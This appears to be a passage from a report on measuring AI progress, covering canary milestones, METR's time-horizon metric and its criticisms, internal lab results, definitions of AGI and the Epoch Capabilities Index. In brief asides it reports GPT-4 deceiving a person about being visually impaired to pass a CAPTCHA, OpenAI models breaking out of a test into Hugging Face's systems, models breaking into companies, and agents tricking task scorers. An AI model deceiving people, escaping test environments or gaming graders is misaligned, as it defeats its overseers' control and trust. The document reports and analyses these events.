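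Some people did take this as a warning. In June 2023 a reader of Wood's post wrote that the canary "has already started singing", because ChatGPT had pretended to be visually impaired to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA. But because of recent progress, one respondent to Wood's survey no longer thought the Turing test was a good canary. Alexander described people abandoning tests in this way, and naming the test in advance did not prevent it. Etzioni's article also did not commit anyone to start work on off-switches when a canary fell.

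The full Turing test was passed next, although by Etzioni's reasoning human-level AI should have arrived first. The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality* reports a 2025 study in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a Llama model from Meta convinced human judges that they were people more than half the time. The philosopher John Etchemendy, who conducted the 2020 interview, had objected that a machine could use tricks to pass any finite conversation, and the result supports that objection. Etzioni answered that a true test would be much stricter and would begin with the whole SAT, the American college entrance exam, including essays. The SAT should not be difficult for models that solve research-level mathematics. But Etzioni also wanted the machine to make the same mistakes as people, so a model could now fail by making too few.

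Self-driving cars are harder to score. Waymo, Google's sister company, had driverless services in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data put its California rides that month at 1,528,823, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo says its cars crash far less than human drivers do, but California regulators called them an "imminent hazard" in November and took them off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

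Etzioni named unusual situations as the weak point of self-driving cars, so it is reasonable to say that this milestone has not been reached. Someone who cares about the average number of crashes could just as reasonably say that it has. The ban doesn't settle the question, because regulators can be right to act on a specific fault in a car that is safer overall. In 2020, Etchemendy worried that people would judge such cars by individual mistakes that an attentive driver would have avoided.

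The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a stronger claim about driving, treating the arrival of self-driving cars as a very low lower bound on when AGI would arrive. He cited Chris Urmson, formerly of Google's self-driving project, whose earliest date for their deployment was around 2050. Brooks inferred that AGI must come later still. Driverless taxis arrived decades before 2050, though only in some cities. AI systems learned to converse and prove theorems before cars could drive themselves everywhere. If AGI develops from those systems, driving may not be a prerequisite.

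No AI system does a doctor's whole job as Etzioni described it, although chatbots can question a patient and discuss possible complications. Automatic formulation of learning problems is further along. Given a short request, a coding agent in 2026 can gather data, label it, choose a measure of error and train a model, which covers most of the steps on Etzioni's list. A person usually still decides what is worth learning. AI seems to be reaching this milestone gradually, several years before Kokotajlo expected, and there may never be a clear date when it was reached.

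How much warning the canaries gave is still unknown, because AI has not reached human level on the stricter definitions. The conversation canary fell more than three and a half years ago. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that AI is speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop, and that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. If it does, conversation will have given less than five years' warning, and the automation of machine learning perhaps only one or two. Five years might be enough to pass laws and build institutions, but only if that work had started when the conversation canary fell.

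The event that alarmed people most in 2026 was not on Etzioni's list. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test, which was close to an answer one of Wood's respondents had given three years earlier that included an AI "taking control of systems outside of scope of project". *Etzioni on AI* (2026) reports that Etzioni and the physicist Max Tegmark debated whether the breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that new warnings from the AI industry revived the wider debate about losing control of AI. A sign that people name in advance can still be ambiguous if they don't also say which explanations would mean it doesn't count.

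Cremer and Whittlestone's graph is difficult to score for a similar reason. They suggested that others build benchmarks for the canaries but set no pass marks. AI systems can now clearly handle grammar, reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning. Developers achieved this by training large networks to predict text, without first building a separate component for binding variables to symbols. The networks may have learned something equivalent internally, in which case the prerequisite was met in a form that nobody watching for it would have noticed. If they didn't, variable binding was not a prerequisite for these abilities, and the graph's arrows were wrong to
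 show it as one.

Flexible memory raises the same difficulty. Most released models do not revise what they learned in training as people use them. They manage long tasks by rereading earlier text or keeping notes, yet they can draw analogies and work toward distant goals, which the graph placed after flexible memory. Cremer and Whittlestone said an arrow means only that reaching one milestone makes the next more likely, so reaching later milestones without flexible memory doesn't strictly refute them. But this weaker claim also makes the arrows less useful as warnings.

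Two other milestones on their list were learning from small amounts of data, and scaling up without needing disproportionately more data and computing power. Much of the progress since then came from using vastly more of both. The experts had correctly identified limitations of deep learning, but developers made progress without solving some of them. Similarly, the bots in the election example became fluent because general language models did, without anyone first solving sentiment detection.

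Cremer and Whittlestone knew that a mistaken canary could waste money and draw attention away from more important developments. They still preferred a low threshold for calling something a canary, because monitoring a false one does less harm than missing a transformation. They also argued that without a shared map, officials would fall back on the guesses of individual scholars, which would probably be wrong more often.

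Cremer and Whittlestone also worried that the map could speed up the progress it was supposed to warn about. If a milestone unlocks many others, regulators have good reason to watch it, and developers have the same reason to work on it. They advised caution and wanted the researchers involved to hear about the risks, but judged that the public would gain more from time to deliberate than it would lose. Their own graph probably did little harm of this kind, since developers made so much of their progress by a route it did not show.

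## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

Canary milestones are all-or-nothing, and people can argue for years about whether AI has reached one. A measure that changes with every new model avoids some of these arguments and shows how fast AI is improving. The best-known such measure is the time horizon, which METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped start the campaign for an AI slowdown before the subject reached the front pages in summer 2026.

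### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years of experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

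METR then runs an AI agent, which is a model equipped with software tools, several times on each task. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program. The agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, but its speed doesn't count because METR uses human time only to gauge how hard a task is.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

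P(success) = σ(α(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and σ turns any number into a probability. The fit gives two numbers for each model, α and h. The slope α describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is one half.

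Suppose a model has an h of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A one-hour task is three doublings shorter than 8 hours, so the model's chance of success is σ(1.8), or about 86%. On a 16-hour task it is σ(−0.6), or about 35%. The chance of success is 80% when the expression inside σ equals ln 4, or about 1.39. That is 2.3 doublings below 8 hours, or about 1.6 hours. The model's horizon is therefore 8 hours at 50% reliability and about 1.6 hours at 80%.

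METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take people, so the horizon is not, as many people assume, the length of time an AI system can work alone. A model also does not have an even chance on every task near its horizon. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Stringing short tasks together does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them.

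### From minutes to a work week

In METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates when it estimates the horizons, so the regular exponential growth comes from the data rather than the method.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
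| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, so the horizon grows about sevenfold a year instead of less than fivefold. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

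METR's estimates changed in January 2026 mainly because older models did worse on its new collection of tasks and newer ones did better, not because AI had suddenly sped up. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but concedes that it had no rigid rule for choosing them and that they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Anyone who used the chart to warn of an acceleration would have had to separate the effect of the new tasks from any change in AI.

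By then the test was also running out of hard tasks. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest measured horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that model, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

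Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the doubling time METR had measured since 2023, progress from the bottom of that range to the top would take almost 16 months. The interval was so wide because the tests included few very long tasks and the model could do most of them. Cotra reported that of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. This is *saturation*, which occurs when top models score so high on a benchmark that their scores can no longer be used to distinguish them.

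In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the last point on the old chart. By the time OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the most widely cited measure of AI progress had stopped registering new models.

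METR published a replacement on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month rate. In January, Cotra had given only about a one-in-five chance of a horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year.

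### Tasks that need judgment

A program can check whether code runs, so developers can train a model on coding by rewarding it automatically for each success. This is much harder when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new research direction. METR therefore added tasks that require judgment and have some bearing on whether AI could automate AI research.

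Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, a model designed a new test of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the design. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, but the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, now get a rating of "borderline above the bar" for designing them, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

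METR's staff design tests professionally, so they are well placed to judge whether a proposed test is worth running. But they are a small group from one organization, and other experts might look for different things. The ratings are too coarse to yield a doubling time. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

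The weaker results on judgment limit what we can infer from the work-week figure. A model might correctly build an experiment that takes a week of work and still be poor at deciding which experiment to build. If so, AI would speed up the parts of research that a program can check, but people would still have to choose the direction. This division of work may not last, since the ratings improved over one year.

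### How solid the numbers are

A model's horizon depends on choices about how the curve is fitted, which readers rarely see. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It then tried other reasonable curves and found that they could lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

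METR traced much of this to failures on very easy tasks. It took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped below 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours, as one would expect from better results.

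A few tasks can matter just as much. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to a little over 7 hours. The drop came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks at which this model was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can influence a horizon. *How to game the METR plot* had made a similar complaint about the original tests. It counted only six tasks between 2 and 4 hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on such contests.

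The human times are uncertain too. In the January version, people had successfully completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that 29% of all 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate. METR found that four-fifths of such estimates are within about a factor of four of the true length. Random errors of this size do not cancel out, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated. METR's rough correction would lower the horizons of the best models at the time by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

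In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (November 2026) recalculated the horizons to test how much errors in the human times affect the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

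The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. Such an error also affects a forecast less than its size suggests. If all the horizons were off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, the predicted date of a given horizon would be off by a little over four months at 3.6 months per doubling.

An error that grows with task length would be worse. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they would have if the people who did the easy tasks had done them, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Nguyen and Fithian argue separately that equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability, since 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. They do not dispute the exponential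 growth.

### Clean tasks and 50% reliability

Critics object that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. A typical job involves other people, partly stated goals and undocumented history, and no program can score the result. METR largely agrees. In its original research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. METR defends the tidy tasks as fair because people and agents get the same instructions and start with the same lack of background.

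A contractor who has never seen a piece of software may need much longer to repair it than the engineer who maintains it, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. METR also defends the trend by pointing to similar exponential growth it found in several other fields, although the horizons differed greatly between fields. That supports using the chart to judge how fast AI is improving, but not which jobs it can do today.

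Other critics consider a 50% success rate a low bar. METR replies that the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones. For the imaginary model with an 8-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about two and a half minutes. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the measurement, since even a perfect model would never reach 99% if errors in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible.

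METR's reply addresses growth better than it addresses usefulness. Two models whose horizons double at the same rate can still be years apart in reliability, and a business that needs 99% reliability will have to wait much longer than it would expect from the headline figure.

### What happens on real work at OpenAI and Google

Companies that use their own models every day can check whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

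OpenAI followed this in November with a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model. The two reports are compatible, since the September one didn't give a success rate for the intern on tasks that take days. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on real assignments from employees than on METR's original tasks.

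The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap discredits the famous charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons on the METR scale with those calculated from work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the METR-scale figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimated that the best model available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on the METR scale. That was 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

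METR did not measure the larger number in these comparisons. Naam used METR horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of general ability that Epoch AI fits to results from many benchmarks. Any error in converting the scores to horizons makes the ratio wrong too. The hours may not be equivalent either. If a company counts how long a task would take its own experienced staff, its hours represent more work than METR's, because METR times people who are new to the project.

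Using 80% probably makes the gap look larger, too. Employees don't check that a request is feasible before they hand it to an agent, and impossible tasks are among the objections Naam answers. Suppose that 15% of the assignments given to the imaginary 8-hour model were impossible, regardless of length. To succeed at 80% of all assignments, it would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon would fall from 1.6 hours to about 20 minutes, although its ability had not changed. Its 50% horizon would fall proportionally much less, from 8 hours to a little over 5.

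OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. If its agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon must be around two or three hours, many times the 12 minutes implied at 80%. A work week is roughly 13 to 20 times as long as that 50% horizon. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's agents may have used older models than GPT-6 Astra, but it suggests that the gap is large even if the 80% figures exaggerate it. Naam is right that nobody should read the METR chart as a record of what AI does in an office.

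Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of the METR chart predicts. If that continues, the chart will overstate progress on real work by more each year. If the gap instead stayed at a factor of 33, the horizon on real work would grow as fast as the horizon on METR's tasks and trail it by about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling.

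Four months is a short period for such a conclusion. On the METR trend, task length would double only about once in that time, and employees may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hold down the success rate. A company could test this by giving its newest model the same assignments that an older one attempted in June. Data from a third company would also help, but Naam complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

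### What a longer horizon implies about danger

A longer horizon is direct evidence that a model can carry out work with many steps, noticing its mistakes and recovering from them. This ability matters for safety because breaking into a well-defended network or running a machine learning project requires it. METR's tasks come from the same fields. A model that can do a week of such work can attempt operations that are beyond a model limited to an hour.

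Hacking may also be closer to METR's tasks than most office work is. METR's tasks have a clear criterion for success, and an attacker often finds out quickly whether malicious code worked. The gap that Naam found in research work could therefore be smaller for cyberattacks, although none of the figures from OpenAI or Google test this. On the other hand, a real company may have security staff watching, which could widen the gap.

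Whether 50% is a low bar depends on how much harm a failure does. It is far too low for a hospital that wants an AI system to set drug doses. A criminal who can try again for a few dollars may find it ample. Five independent attempts at 50% would give a 97% chance of at least one success, but GPT-5's results show that attempts on the same task are far from independent. It failed every attempt on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying those would not have helped the criminal. Trying many different targets would work better than attacking one repeatedly.

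The horizon doesn't measure propensity, so it could not have shown that Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Claude Mythos 5. It is also a poor measure of dangers outside software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a week in programming might correspond to minutes in another field. Some harmful acts also take little time. A person can write a convincing fraudulent email in ten minutes, and models passed a ten-minute horizon years ago.

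The trend gives a rough estimate of the lead time to someone who already knows which ability to worry about. Suppose an official believes that a model able to complete a month-long software project would be dangerous. A work month is about four work weeks, or two doublings beyond the November 2026 figure, which takes a little over seven months at the current rate and 14 months at the old one. If the horizons were off by a factor of 2.3, the shorter estimate would shift by about four months, more than half its length. METR's chart doesn't show where danger begins, so the official would need some other basis for choosing a month over a week or a year.

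## General scores of ability and what their units mean

The time horizon mostly measures software work. Judging how close AI is to matching people in general, or how much better one model is than the last, requires a score that covers many abilities. Some researchers start from a definition of AGI and test how much of it a model meets. Others combine results from existing benchmarks into one number. Either way, researchers still have to work out what a gain of ten points means.

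### Turning a definition of AGI into a score

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" system did at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reached the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" reached the 99th. A system could earn its grade on one narrow task or on a wide range of them. ChatGPT got the lowest grade for a general system, "emerging".

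Google DeepMind's newer framework is more detailed. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists ten abilities, including perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning. For each ability, testers would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults, then see where the system falls in the human range. The company still needed many of the tests when it announced the framework, so it opened a competition to build them.

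Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further and calculated a total score. They define AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they score AI on ten abilities worth 10 points each. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results and that most modern IQ tests follow. The tasks are often simple for people, such as finding a path through a maze or retelling a story after a delay.

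| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Because the abilities were fixed beforehand, nobody can drop inconvenient ones after seeing a model's results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as the definition's main strength, but notes that the definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

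The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a later model that is far better at the subject cannot score higher. A model with a total below 100% could still be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one able to engineer a pandemic and one able to run a cyber campaign against a power grid.

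### How a 90% total can hide a missing ability

Two imaginary systems could both total 90%, one by scoring 10 points on nine of the abilities and none on storing long-term memories, and the other by scoring 9 points on all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues use the first case to warn against relying on their own total, since such a system would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

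Suppose each score is the chance that the ability holds up when a job requires it, and that these chances are independent. On a job that needs all ten abilities, the first system always fails and the second succeeds 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%. On a job that needs everything except long-term storage, the first system always succeeds and the second succeeds 0.9⁹ of the time, or about 39%. The first system's lack of long-term storage would make it a poor employee, but it is the more dangerous of the two if a cyberattack takes only an afternoon.

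Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that punishes gaps. It uses the generalized mean,

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores for n abilities and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, and at −1 it is harsher still. Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 falls from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

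Fourati argues that the lower figures are more realistic, partly because GPT-5 scored only 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support, because 18% on that test and 24% on another scale need not represent similar ability. The new total also depends on an arbitrary choice of the positive number that replaces each zero to avoid multiplying by zero. Fourati uses a tiny number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but using one percentage point would give about 39%.

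It's also unclear how much the missing ability limits models. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that rereading long records would not work as a substitute for memory on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A year later, models were completing software tasks that take a person a work week, mostly by taking notes and rereading. At least in software, the substitute has worked better than that warning suggests.

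### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that today's AI systems already have general intelligence. Daily Nous summarizes their case in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They use a common definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They say there is no exact threshold, but people can recognize clear cases without one. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and that by this standard language models have already shown more than we ask of a person.

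They also answer common objections to calling models intelligent. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. Models rarely act unless someone gives them a task, but the same was true of the Oracle of Delphi, and an oracle that always answered correctly would be intelligent. Models also need far more data than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who reached it in a year.

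Daniel Story, commenting on the summary, thought the definition had shifted. It starts with almost everything people can do, but when critics point out that some human tasks require a body, Chen and colleagues call that requirement biased. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behavior at all, because a large enough table of stored answers could give all the right replies and nobody would call it intelligent.

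The gap between "57%" and "already here" comes mostly from different definitions of general intelligence. In ordinary speech, a person with severe amnesia still counts as generally intelligent, so someone could accept every number in the table above and still agree with Chen and colleagues. The dispute also matters less for safety than it seems to. If Maudlin's table contained working attack code, it could do the same harm as an intelligent machine. The fact that models need a task to get started also offers little protection, since the ones that broke into real companies in 2026 were all carrying out tasks people had given them.

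### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a score that Epoch AI fits to results from many benchmarks, without relying on a definition of intelligence. It combines benchmarks because no single one can track progress for long. Early models all score near 0% on the hard tests, and later models score near the maximum on the easy ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They borrowed from *item response theory*, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The central formula is

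score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The function σ, which METR's formula for time horizons also uses, turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer adjusts C for every model, and D and α for every benchmark, to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common through other models that share benchmarks with each.

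Suppose two models take a benchmark with a slope of 1. One scores 27%, or σ(−1), so its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty. The other scores 88%, or σ(2), so its capability is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and three units above the first model's capability. On a benchmark with a different slope, the same scores would imply a different gap. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two real benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the current scale.

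| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If two models scored 27% and 88% on WeirdML, those results would imply a gap of about 38 points between their general ability scores, while the same results on ARC-AGI would imply a gap of about 14. The fit has to reconcile such results across all the benchmarks each model was tested on.

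The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI later fixed the scale by setting GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so those scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

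A single index of ability can't describe a model completely. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark for identifying where a photograph was taken. But the index predicted most benchmark scores well, and it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

### Whether a point is always the same size

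Epoch AI calls the scale linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that even the claim of linearity has no firm basis. To say that progress is speeding up, or that a new model is a big leap, one needs a scale with equal units, like degrees on a thermometer. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability.

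The first problem with the ECI's units is the choice of σ, the *link function*, which converts scores into distances. Under the usual S-shaped curve, going from 27% to 50% is almost equal to going from 88% to 95%, with gains of 1 unit and 0.95 units. If the curve were a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first gain would be more than three times as large as the second. The data provide little basis for choosing between the two curves. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at both ends, it fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve.

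Lewis concedes that this choice mostly affects fine detail. A model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank, so the overall picture looks much the same under any sensible curve. The larger problem is that people design benchmarks around the models they currently have. Ranks show this problem in an extreme form. The top rank rises by one if a company releases a single excellent model, but by a hundred if the company reaches the same model through a hundred small upgrades, although AI has improved by the same amount in both cases.

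The ECI is less crude than that, but new benchmarks could distort it in a similar way. If each new generation of tests separates similar models more sharply than the last, scores will jump after small improvements. The slope α is meant to correct for this, but it can do so only if every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, which Lewis finds hard to believe of tests as different as coding and geography. Without that assumption, the data give only the order of the models. A stricter version of the theory, which requires all benchmarks to have the same slope, does produce equal intervals, but on a scale of ability to answer benchmark questions, which Lewis considers the wrong thing to measure.

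Time horizons have real units, but treating minutes as the measure of capability gives an odd result. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so on this measure one update advanced AI further than all previous research combined.

The same update looks modest when counted in doublings. Going from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, about a fifth of the 6.4 doublings between the first GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6's horizon was also very uncertain, and Lewis calculated that its gain at 80% reliability was only about 40% of everything before it. But the oddity doesn't depend on one noisy result, because whenever a horizon more than doubles, the gain in minutes is larger than the entire previous horizon.

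Lewis suspects that the exponential growth comes largely from measuring tasks by the time people need. That time rises steeply as a task approaches the limit of a person's ability, so steady improvement in AI would show up as repeated doublings. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors at tasks from METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as capable. Nguyen and Fithian provide some independent support. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, the results nearly matched METR's chart on its usual logarithmic scale. They also warn that the same relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks.

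The minutes are still meaningful because employers pay for labor by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much in some jobs. Lewis accepts this use of the horizon as reasonable, but notes that the measured effect on programmers' productivity has followed the chart only loosely.

Lewis's post drew little opposition on this central point. A commenter on the forum version, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees. Another commenter pointed out that temperature once had the same problem. Thermometers based on different materials agree at the points where their makers calibrate them to match but diverge elsewhere, and physicists took a long time to settle on a scale.

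The comparison with temperature suggests a partial defense of the ECI, which is that the index can be useful for forecasting without measuring how much more capable AI has become. Even if a point has no fixed meaning, a straight trend on the index can be extended to predict next year's benchmark scores, and those predictions can be tested. Ho and colleagues report that a forecast made this way in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

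### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

An earlier dispute was also about how a score relates to the ability it measures. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models, for example, could barely do simple arithmetic until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. This was worrying because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

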